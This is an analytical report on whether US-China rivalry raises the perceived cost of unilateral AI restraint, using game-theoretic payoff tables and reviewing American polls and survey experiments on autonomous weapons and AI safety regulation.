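# Strategic competition and the perceived cost of unilateral AI restraint

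## The claim and what would have to be measured

Strategic competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is rivalry in which each side judges its AI progress by its power relative to the other. The phrase usually refers to the United States and China. In American politics, it implies that China gains if the US slows down, tests or limits its AI systems while China promises nothing in return. *Unilateral restraint* is restraint without any commitment from the rival, and the belief that it puts a country at too great a disadvantage is now a common argument against new rules for AI companies.

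Politicians of both parties make the argument. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and the view of Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, that a country behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" at a Senate hearing in May 2025. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that recommendation alongside President Trump's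 slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

Quotations like these show that the argument is widespread, but not how much difference the rivalry makes, because a senator or company that dislikes regulation for other reasons can cite China too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that OpenAI has opposed particular rules, such as those on copyrighted material, on the ground that they would hurt the US in the race. Collecting speeches cannot show whether OpenAI would have opposed the same rules if there were no Chinese competitors.

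### Three links

The argument joins three causal links:

1. Rivalry raises the *perceived cost* of restraint, which is what a decision-maker believes restraint would lose, rightly or wrongly.
2. The higher perceived cost changes what the decision-maker does.
3. The decision changes what the rival does.

Each of these can hold while the next fails. Someone may come to think a testing rule is more costly and still support it, because the cost seemed small to begin with or because the danger that testing might catch seems larger. Only people who were nearly indifferent about the rule change their minds. Researchers can most easily measure the beliefs of ordinary voters, but voters do not sign executive orders or schedule model releases, so their beliefs could shift a lot without any change in policy.

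Inferring a government's beliefs from its decisions is also unreliable. When a government drops a safety rule and cites China, its officials may have feared China, or they may have wanted fewer rules anyway and picked the reason most likely to persuade.

If fear of China leads the US to drop a testing rule, China may speed up in response or continue as before for its own reasons. Arbel and Tokson argue that American speed often helps Chinese developers keep up. Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which uses extra computation to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release alone proved that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, also a reasoning model. The timing fits the argument, but one case isn't enough to establish when DeepSeek would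 have finished R1 if OpenAI had waited.

Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and that American haste could provoke it to start. If they are right, the perceived cost of restraint exceeds the *actual cost*, which is what a country would lose through restraint given how its rival would respond. An official who assumes that China will sprint regardless counts all the damage from a Chinese sprint as a cost of American caution, even where that caution would have made the sprint less likely.

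### What goes into the perceived cost

To measure the effect of rivalry, one first needs a definition of the thing it is supposed to raise:

perceived cost = (rise in the believed chance that the rival takes the lead × loss if it does) + domestic cost

*Domestic cost* covers whatever restraint would lose if no foreign rival existed: late products, forgone revenue, the expense of the tests themselves.

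The quantity in brackets is an increase in probability. An official who is certain that China will overtake the US regardless should therefore see little strategic cost in a testing rule, however much she dreads that outcome, and so should an official who is certain that China never will. On this definition, unilateral restraint is most worrying to people who think the restraint itself would decide the contest. A survey question about whether China is winning doesn't measure that belief.

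Suppose an official rates the loss from a Chinese lead at 100 on an arbitrary scale. When rivalry is low, she believes a six-month testing rule would raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 5 percentage points, so the part of the rule's cost that depends on the rival is 0.05 × 100 = 5. When rivalry is high, she believes the same rule would raise the chance by 20 points, so that part becomes 0.20 × 100 = 20. If the domestic cost is 8 in both cases, the increase in rivalry adds 15 to the total cost, raising it from 13 to 28.

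The example holds the loss constant, but real rivalry may change it. If an official would have put the loss at 40 in calmer times and puts it at 100 now, the total rises from 0.05 × 40 = 2 to 0.20 × 100 = 20, an increase of 18. Two officials can also arrive at the same total from opposite beliefs, one expecting a small chance of disaster and the other a large chance of a mild setback. New information about how fast China is catching up might change the second official's estimate but not the first's. This is reason enough to ask about the chance and the loss separately.

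Beliefs about the loss vary widely. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think that the first country to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and others who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a lead would last. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, that ideas spread through papers, staff moves and copying, and that AI products show few of the network effects that would let an early leader keep its market. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades. They consider the strongest case for a lasting lead to be an AI system good enough to improve itself, but doubt it because returns usually diminish and because hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. Rendall and colleagues are less dismissive, and suggest that the work AI coding agents already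 do in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of such self-improvement. The disagreement about the actual cost remains open, but the perceived cost depends on which view the decision-maker holds.

The formula deliberately leaves out the safety benefit of restraint, meaning the accidents and misuse that slower or better-tested development would prevent. In a statement that Arbel and Tokson quote, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of "not moving fast enough" outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose aims differ from those of the people in charge of them. A person could agree because she thinks delay would be very harmful or because she thinks misaligned AI is unlikely to do much harm, and only the first belief concerns China. A survey question only about whether the US should slow down measures the combined effect of these beliefs, so a change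 in the answers could come from a change in either one.

The effect is the difference between the perceived cost of a given act of restraint under high rivalry and the perceived cost of the same act, to the same person, under low rivalry. In the example, the difference is 15.

No one can observe both numbers, because at any moment the official lives in only one state of the world, and what she would have believed in the other is a counterfactual. Asking her again two years later does not solve the problem, since the models, the government and her job may all have changed along with the rivalry. Comparing officials who see the rivalry as intense with officials who do not fails too. People who work on defence probably see more rivalry and also value military advantage more, and they would value it more even if relations with China improved. Researchers can instead run a *survey experiment*,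 in which they randomly assign people to read different information about the rival and then compare the groups' average answers.

### Rivalry, talk of a race, and who is racing

A survey experiment of this sort varies what people read, while the rivalry itself stays the same. The difference matters because the worry about race talk is older than most of the policies now in dispute. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In a short paper finished that November, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of the race narrative that was spreading in response, as well as those of an actual race. The dangers they named included incentives to cut corners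 on safety and governance, and a higher risk of conflict. They acknowledged that research groups really were competing for a small pool of talent and that governments had announced ambitions to lead, but they thought researchers could frame the rush to powerful AI in ways that would encourage collaboration instead.

A year later, an article in Foreign Affairs (2019) put the worry more bluntly, arguing that each country faced less danger from falling behind than from the perception of a race prompting everyone to deploy unsafe AI. The race framing has persisted despite these warnings, and in June 2026 Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy was still publishing against it in an anthology of essays, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026).

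Arbel and Tokson describe how talk of an AI race could create one. One government calls AI a race and invests accordingly, the other reads the investment as a threat and responds, and each round of spending then provides new evidence that the race is real. If this happens, race talk is both a cause and a product of rivalry, and a historical study that finds both rising together cannot show which one raised the perceived cost of restraint. An experiment with news stories isolates the effect of the talk, but it would miss any part of the effect that comes from events people would notice without race talk, such as a Chinese model outperforming the American ones.

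Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, further distinguishes between people racing and incentives that make racing wise. She compares the situation to chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are obviously playing chess, but that doesn't make chess the winning strategy. She points out that people use talk of a race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on persuading the other players to slow down, since everyone presumes those players won't change course. Both justifications require that the incentives really be those of a race. In this report's terms, she is saying that visible haste is evidence of the perceived cost of restraint but poor evidence of its actual cost.

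It also matters who the rival is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the race between the US and China began as a fiction, promoted almost exclusively in the West, and that the real race to AGI is between companies with headquarters mostly in the US. That may go too far for 2026, but people do mistake competition between companies for competition between countries. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also describe overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. They mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, whose closest competitors were based nearby, urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks in order to win.

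When a company considers a pause, most of what it expects to lose may be customers and staff who would go to another American company, which would not be a gain for China. A study could separate this concern from concern about China by varying which companies the restraint binds. A rule for every American developer would remove most of the disadvantage against other American companies but leave the disadvantage against China. If a manager objects to pausing alone but would accept such a rule, competition with China was not her main objection.

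Finally, *conditional restraint*, which one side offers or keeps up only if the rival does likewise, has to be measured separately. It should raise the rival's perceived chance of taking the lead much less, since the rival is slowing too, and the remaining fear is that the rival will cheat. In the running example, the testing rule has a perceived cost of 28 as a unilateral measure under high rivalry. As part of an agreement with inspections, it might cost only 12, with the same 8 for domestic costs and 4 for the fear of cheating. Rivalry could therefore greatly increase the perceived cost of acting alone while hardly affecting that of acting together. A researcher who asked only about "slowing down" would then conclude that the public had turned against restraint in general, when it had turned only against unilateral restraint.

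### Two games with opposite advice

Whether an offer of conditional restraint is worth making depends on what each side would do if it trusted the other. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In an *assurance game*, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

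Abraham and colleagues derive both from one small model. Two countries choose at the same moment between normal and accelerated development, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The winner receives A and the other country B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. And if either country accelerates, both pay a shared cost c for the added danger. The situation is a prisoner's dilemma when

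(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and an assurance game when the left side is smaller than c. The left side is the drop in the chance of coming first, multiplied by what a country loses by coming second. That is the rival-dependent part of the perceived cost, with domestic cost set at zero.

This condition can be applied to the invented official. Let A be 110 and B be 10, so the loss from coming second is 100, and let the shared danger c be 10. She believes restraint lowers the chance of coming first by 5 percentage points under low rivalry (x = 0.45) and by 20 points under high rivalry (x = 0.30). Each cell below lists the American payoff first.

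Low rivalry, an assurance game:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 60, 60 | 45, 55 |
| **US races** | 55, 45 | 50, 50 |

High rivalry, a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| **US races** | 70, 30 | 50, 50 |

Under high rivalry, the US gets 70 instead of 60 by racing against a cautious China, and 50 instead of 30 by racing against a reckless one. Racing is better in both cases, so reassurance from Beijing would not change that choice. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as penalties for a side that inspectors catch cheating. Under low rivalry, the US does best by matching China. It gets 60 from restraint and 55 from racing if China restrains itself, but 45 and 50 if China does not, so it should hold back whenever it thinks Chinese restraint is at least as likely as not.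 Inspections and credible signals can then be enough without penalties, because neither side wants to cheat on a partner it trusts.

The two tables differ only in the 15 points that rivalry added to the perceived cost. An effect of that size could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on the size of the shared danger. If the shared danger had been 30, the official would have been in an assurance game at both levels of rivalry, and if it had been 3, she would have faced a prisoner's dilemma at both.

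The same condition allows for the counterargument that competition can push rivals towards coordination. Abraham and colleagues count instability between great powers among the dangers in c, along with misuse and loss of control, and intense rivalry plausibly makes that instability worse. If rivalry raised c from 10 to 25 while raising the perceived cost to 20, the official would be back in an assurance game and have a reason to seek an agreement. But she would need more trust than before, and rivalry can make that trust harder to come by. On these payoffs, restraint is worthwhile only if the believed chance of Chinese restraint is at least the perceived cost divided by the shared danger. That threshold would rise from 5/10, or 50 percent, under low rivalry to 20/25, or 80 percent.

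The model has two players and a single round, and later work on races relaxes much of this setup. Two of its assumptions directly affect what would have to be measured. One is that a lone racer creates all the danger, so unilateral restraint does not improve safety at all. That is too strong for many real safety measures. A company that tests its own model prevents some accidents with that model, and Abraham and colleagues themselves list the case in which two racers create more danger than one.

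The other assumption is that both countries see the same payoffs. American officials might believe the high-rivalry table while Chinese officials believe the low-rivalry one. The US would then race regardless, and China, which would have restrained itself if it trusted the US, would expect this and race too. Both would get 50, even though China had been willing to hold back, and American officials would take the Chinese race as proof that they had been right. Chinese beliefs are harder to judge from outside. In an April 2025 speech quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and warned of its "unprecedented risks and challenges", but a leader could say both things whichever table he or she believed.

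## Autonomous weapons: how opinion changes when a rival builds them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A country practises unilateral restraint if it refuses to build such weapons while its rivals build them. Pollsters have asked the public about that choice since at least 2018, but their questions measure support for the weapons, not the perceived cost of going without them. Fear of falling behind is therefore only one possible reason for a rise in support.

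### Horowitz's experiment and Carpenter's objection

When a survey question doesn't mention a rival, opponents of autonomous weapons usually outnumber supporters. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), a study of attitudes to these weapons, puts opposition at about 55 percent in a survey of Americans by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. In *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons*, Carpenter (2013) noted that military personnel, veterans and people with family in the military were more strongly opposed than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all. In a December 2018 survey of 26 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 61 percent opposed the weapons and 22 percent supported them (Human Rights Watch, 2019). Ipsos conducted the survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch coordinates.

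Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested how firm this opposition was. He asked some respondents a plain question and gave others added context, for instance that the weapons would protect American troops or were more effective than the alternatives. With the plain question, 48 percent were opposed and 38 percent in favour. Horowitz (2016) reports in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary.

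He told an audience at Colgate University that news about rivals had the same effect. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports him saying that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that US adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology. A rise in support can't justify that claim on its own. Someone may still think it wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, but support the weapon because the alternative now looks worse.

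Carpenter objected to what Horowitz concluded from the experiment. Campaigners had argued that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" in cases treaties don't cover. Horowitz replied that it was too early to say so, because opinion depended so much on context. Carpenter argued that his results had no bearing on the matter, because conscience concerns what people think is right and he had asked them to think only about short-term military need, ignoring civilian deaths and the gradual dehumanisation of war. She also complained that all his scenarios favoured the weapons, with none in which they malfunctioned or killed civilians.

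Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He wrote that most people know little about autonomous weapons and that politicians and campaigners will shape their views in any real debate, so it is worth finding out which arguments work. He had chosen favourable scenarios because Carpenter's survey had already found opposition. If even those had failed to raise support, the opposition would have been very firm. He also doubted that any question is neutral, since a person who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones whether or not the autonomy bothers them. Carpenter replied that she objected only to this inference from a survey experiment, not to survey experiments in general.

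She seems right about conscience, and Horowitz seems right about method, because finding out how rivalry affects opinion requires varying the context and comparing the answers. But her complaint about one-sided scenarios also applies to questions about rivals. A pollster who asks only about rivals that build the weapons can learn how far support rises, but not how far it would fall if people read that China had stopped, or had offered to stop if the US did. Horowitz himself thought unfavourable conditions would increase opposition and were worth testing.

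### Two polls, seven years apart

Brookings, a Washington think tank, polled 2,000 adult internet users in August 2018. It asked whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and then whether they should be "if we know adversaries already are developing them". In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, asked 3,128 adults a similar pair of questions about AI-enabled autonomous weapons. Vigers and Lall report the 2025 results in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*.

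| | Support | Oppose | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brookings, 2018:** no rival mentioned | 30% | 39% | 32% |
| **Brookings, 2018:** adversaries already developing them | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| **Gallup, 2025:** no rival mentioned | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| **Gallup, 2025:** other nations develop them first | 53% | 32% | 15% |

Support rose by 15 percentage points in the 2018 Brookings poll and by 14 in the 2025 Gallup poll when respondents were asked about a rival building the weapons. Opposition fell by 14 and 16 points, while the undecided share hardly changed. Strong support also rose, with "definitely yes" answers in the Brookings poll going from 18 to 29 percent. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reports that strong support in the Gallup poll rose by 13 points to 25 percent.

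The two increases came from different questions, so their similarity doesn't establish 15 points as the size of the effect. AI "for warfare" can include software that schedules supply lorries, whereas Gallup asked about weapons. Axios named China in its headline, but Gallup asked about "other nations", so a respondent could have been thinking of China, Russia, Israel or Britain.

Baseline opinion can shift even when the questions stay the same, which is one reason to compare answers within a single survey. In *Adopting AI*, Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023) asked 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 the same questions, and found that opposition to military uses of AI had grown slightly.

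### Asking twice and randomising

How the comparison is made affects what the 15 points mean. Brookings asked its two questions one after the other in the same survey. Neither Brookings nor Gallup describes randomly assigning people to one version of the question.

Asking the same person twice lets researchers see who changed their mind. A net rise of 14 points could come from 14 people in every hundred moving towards support, or from 20 moving towards it and 6 moving away. Researchers who compare two separate groups can't distinguish between these cases.

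The second question adds only the adversary, so some respondents will conclude that the adversary is supposed to make a difference, which makes the effect look larger. Others will repeat their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which makes the effect look smaller. The published percentages don't show which influence was stronger.

Random assignment removes both problems. Each person reads only one version, so they have no earlier answer to revise or defend. Because chance decides who reads which version, the groups should have similar proportions of hawks and doves. In a longer version of his reply to Carpenter, Horowitz points out that if the conditions differ only in the wording being tested, the researcher can be confident that the wording caused any difference in answers.

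Randomising cannot remove what people already believe about rivals, however. In the Gallup poll, 87 percent of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the US within twenty years. Many people who oppose the weapons when the question doesn't mention rivals presumably already assume that other countries are working on them. Telling them so adds little, so the measured shift could be smaller than the full effect of rivalry on their views.

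### Rivals, allies and global limits

In *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel used a survey of 2,500 Americans for two kinds of analysis, one of them observational. The observational analysis found that people who supported lethal AI weapons were more likely to support AI in general, to view militarism and American hegemony favourably, and to believe that other countries were competing with the US. These correlations cannot show that the perceived competition caused the support, since a liking for American dominance could produce both.

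The experiment gave respondents information about what other countries were doing. Support for autonomous weapons rose among people who learned that rivals were already developing them, and also among people who learned that allies were. Competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

The result for allies is hard to explain by threat alone. A British autonomous weapon does not raise the chance that a rival takes the lead, and might lower it if Britain would fight on the American side. If people were responding only to fear of a rival, news about allies should have had little effect on support or even reduced it.

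The result for allies has several possible explanations. People who had moral doubts may have found the weapons more respectable once friendly democracies were building them. They may have concluded that the weapons were coming anyway, so American abstention would achieve nothing. Or they may simply want the US to be ahead of everyone, including its allies, which would fit the correlation with favourable views of American hegemony. Perceived threat could also play a role, since an ally's decision to build might suggest that the ally has seen a danger. DiGiuseppe and colleagues conclude that security concerns can override opposition to these weapons. The experiment is compatible with that conclusion, but imitation or resignation could also explain the result for allies.

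An ally condition gives a rough estimate of how much of the effect has nothing to do with rivalry. In a hypothetical case where news about rivals raised support by 12 points and news about allies raised it by 9, only 3 points would be specific to rivals, but in a poll that asked only about adversaries, all 12 would look like an effect of rivalry. The subtraction isn't exact, because people may be more willing to imitate an ally than an adversary, in which case the 9 points would overstate how much imitation contributes to the 12. Brookings had no such comparison, and Gallup's "other nations" combined rivals and allies.

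The finding about global limits weakens the claim that rivalry turns people against restraint. Someone can consistently favour building the weapons if China builds them and also favour a treaty under which neither country does, as a player in an assurance game would. The experiment fits this pattern, since news of foreign programmes reduced support for unilateral restraint but not for shared limits. The Gallup figures therefore don't show that Americans would reject an agreement, because Gallup asked a different question.

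The size of the groups limits what the absence of an effect can show. If 2,500 people were divided equally into three groups, reading about rivals, allies or neither, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be about 5 points. A true fall of 2 or 3 points in support for cooperation would probably have gone undetected, but one as large as Gallup's 14-point rise in support for the weapons would have been hard to miss. The result also doesn't support the counterargument that competition pushes rivals towards coordination, because it shows no rise in support for global limits.

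For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments on each side before asking about a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. One opposing argument was that constraints on the US and its allies could give enemies the upper hand. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, while 74 to 81 percent found the arguments in favour convincing. After considering both sides, 74 percent wanted the US to work for the treaty, with little difference between Republicans and Democrats.

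A majority can accept the rivalry argument and still want mutual limits. Everyone in the poll heard the same arguments, so the results can't show what support would have been without the rivalry argument. Support had fallen 7 points from 81 percent in March 2024. That is more than sampling error would usually produce in surveys of this size, but the poll doesn't show whether growing rivalry caused the fall.

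A choice between building and banning also leaves out intermediate kinds of restraint, such as research without deployment. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) offered 1,976 adults that option in February 2026, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of its models. Only 21 percent wanted to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent wanted research without deployment and 13 percent opposed even the research. When a separate question mentioned enemies who might use such weapons against the US, 71 percent agreed that the country should research and develop them, "even if we choose not to deploy them". Some of the 53 percent who supported development in Gallup's rival scenario may also have wanted the US to develop the weapons but hold them in reserve.

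### Rivalry beside other influences

Opinion on these weapons also responds strongly to facts unrelated to rivals. *Algorithmic Aversion?* randomly assigned 999 Americans to read one of five versions of a story about a counterinsurgency operation under a UN mandate, in which a commander could send either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Most people were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but preferences shifted rapidly towards it when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. If a survey told people about a rival's weapon and also let them infer that it worked well, the results would mix this effect with the effect of rivalry.

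Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran a related experiment in the US, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This is compatible with the finding of DiGiuseppe and colleagues, because respondents were judging whether to use a weapon against an enemy, whereas a rival's arms programme bears on whether to have the weapon at all. Still, making the enemy a hostile state was apparently not enough to change opinion.

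*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for the study, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the US, China and Taiwan. The researchers had preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom.

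The strongest predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each additional point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each point of hawkishness. People who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive, by 0.10 per point, although the researchers had predicted the reverse. They suggest that some respondents may follow the logic of a security dilemma, in which a dangerous technology seems necessary because other states will have it. Another possibility they consider is that people who rate the risks highly simply think AI is important. The survey recorded views at only one point in time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

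Jungherr and colleagues also wrongly predicted that people with little faith in international rules would want military AI more. Support was instead slightly higher among people with more confidence in the international order, again by 0.10 per point, which fits the experiment on global limits. Many people evidently see no conflict between wanting the weapons and believing in international cooperation.

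Trust in China had no clear association with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the US and Taiwan. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, but the association was small. Going from complete trust to complete distrust, six steps on the trust scale, corresponded to an increase of about 0.3 points in support.

That is weak evidence against an effect of rivalry with China. The analysis controlled for hawkishness, so if distrust of China makes people more hawkish and hawkishness makes them favour military AI, the figure for trust would not include that effect. Most of the six uses were also much milder than autonomous killing. And a person can distrust China without knowing what weapons it is developing. Jungherr and colleagues list expectations about adversaries' programmes among the things researchers should measure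 next.

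## American voters: safety rules against the lead over China

Support for military AI rose by 14 or 15 points when pollsters mentioned a rival, but that is a poor guide to how the same mention would affect support for regulation. A safety rule for civilian AI mostly causes delay, whereas a country that gives up a weapon has to do without it. A company tests its model for a few more weeks, which may or may not shrink the lead over China. Voters also have reasons to want such rules that have nothing to do with China, such as fear of fraud or of losing their jobs.

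### An experiment that opened with an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) ran the closest American experiment, which the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then at the University of Oxford, published that January. All 2,000 respondents first read that, according to leading analysts, an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the US and China spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A randomly chosen quarter read nothing more. The others each read one of three messages:

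- **Nationalist:** some American leaders wanted far more investment to stay ahead. A leaked memo by a National Security Council official warned that China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" could get it there first.
- **War risks:** both countries might deploy military AI that they could not understand or control, with catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk called national competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
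- **Common humanity:** the same warning about accidents, followed by Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, for example by committing to common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The second statement describes conditional restraint, since both countries would be bound, and neither statement concerned a rule that the US would adopt alone.

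The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* lists the answers by group. The table leaves out people who neither agreed nor disagreed and those who did not know.

| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
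| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the message about the risks of war had a statistically significant effect, and only on views about military investment. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the Center for the Governance of AI's chapter on the experiment, reports that agreement fell by 27 percent. That cannot mean percentage points, because the share who agreed fell by only 3 points.

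The figure makes sense as a relative change in the average score. The researchers scored answers from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement. If each "don't know" answer receives the average score of the whole sample, the mean is 0.61 in the group without a message and 0.45 in the war-risks group, which is 27 percent lower. The drop is about 0.17 on a scale that spans four points. If the starting mean had been 0.20, the same drop would have been more than 80 percent, so the percentage is a poor guide to how many people changed their minds. Zhang and Dafoe made their data and code public, so anyone can check the calculation.

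Even this small effect could be due to chance. Three messages and two statements give six comparisons, and even if none of the messages had any effect, the chance of at least one comparison passing the usual test of significance would be roughly one in four. The common-humanity message contained the same paragraph about catastrophic accidents but did not reduce support for military investment, so the difference came from either the quotations or chance. Musk's quotation blamed competition between countries and Hawking's did not, so people may have become less keen to race once they saw the race itself as the danger. That would support the counterargument that rivalry can push people towards coordination, except that support for cooperation barely rose.

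The nationalist message comes closest to testing whether more rivalry makes restraint less popular. Support for cooperation was about 3 points lower among people who read it. With roughly 500 people in each group, the margin of error for this difference is about 6 points, so the true effect could be zero or twice the measured one.

A bigger limitation is that the group without a message had also just read about an arms race. If that opening text had raised support for military investment from 35 percent to 49 in all four groups, comparing them would not have revealed the increase. The experiment shows what an alarming message about China adds to a milder one, but it did not measure opinion among people who had read nothing about rivalry.

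The answers to the two statements were almost unrelated. Their correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that the more people favoured one policy, the more they opposed the other. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C* reports a correlation of −0.12 in the war-risks group, which is also weak. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that many people do not see the two policies as mutually exclusive. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which could hide part of the conflict between the two. Still, the result resembles a later finding by DiGiuseppe and colleagues that news of rivals' autonomous weapons programmes did not change support for global limits on such weapons.

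### Strict rules at the price of competitiveness

More recent polls include direct questions about regulation. In March 2025, the polling firm Change Research (2025) asked 2,299 registered voters to choose between two positions. One was that the government should regulate AI strictly for the sake of safety and fairness, even if American companies then innovated more slowly and lost ground to foreign competitors. The other was that it should regulate less, to help the country innovate and compete, even if that meant greater AI risks. Voters could also answer "not sure".

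American voters favored strict AI rules by 62 percent to 20 percent in Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025), with majorities among Democrats, independents and Republicans. In the same survey, 65 percent also thought it worthwhile to try to preserve the American lead over China in AI, ranging from 53 percent of Democrats to 80 percent of Republicans.

The regulation question didn't mention China, but the question listed just before it opened with a statement that the US government had policies to slow China's development of AI. Anyone who answered in that order already had China in mind, so the 62 percent is not a clean measure of opinion on regulation apart from competition with China.

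Change Research polled 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, this time including China in the trade-off. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, including when the question mentioned China. Swartz gives neither percentages nor the full question, and the firm keeps the detailed results in a data portal that requires an account, so his article doesn't show whether naming China brought support below the 62 percent found the year before.

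Two other polls from the spring of 2026 did publish figures. YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026) asked adult citizens whether various industries should be more or less regulated, without mentioning any drawback. The Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let "countries like China" become the world leader. The table counts people who thought limited regulation was the bigger risk as favouring rules.

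| Poll | Stated cost of rules | For rules | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2026 | None | 79% | 5% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | Slower innovation, less competitive companies | 62% | 20% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | China or a similar country might take the lead | 43% | 33% |

Support for rules falls as the questions move towards China, as one would expect if rivalry raised the perceived cost of restraint. But the 36-point gap between the first and last rows doesn't measure that effect, because the questions differ in too many other ways. Someone who wants only mild rules could tell YouGov that AI should be somewhat more regulated and still not support "strict" rules. Napolitan asked about risks rather than policies, and a voter could regard a Chinese lead as the bigger risk but still favour regulation because she doubts that it would give China the lead.

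### Why a majority is not an effect

A forced-choice question measures the share of people who favour rules when the question states a particular drawback. A senator could use this result to judge whether a vote for testing requirements would be unpopular. The effect of rivalry is the difference between that share and the share who would favour the same rules if rivalry were weaker.

In the 2025 poll, where 62 percent chose strict rules, mentioning global competition may have had a large effect or none. If 80 percent would have chosen strict rules without the mention, it lowered support by 18 points, but if 62 percent would have chosen them anyway, it had no effect. A headline that voters want safety even if the US falls behind China can therefore be accurate while fear of China still turns millions of them away from strict rules.

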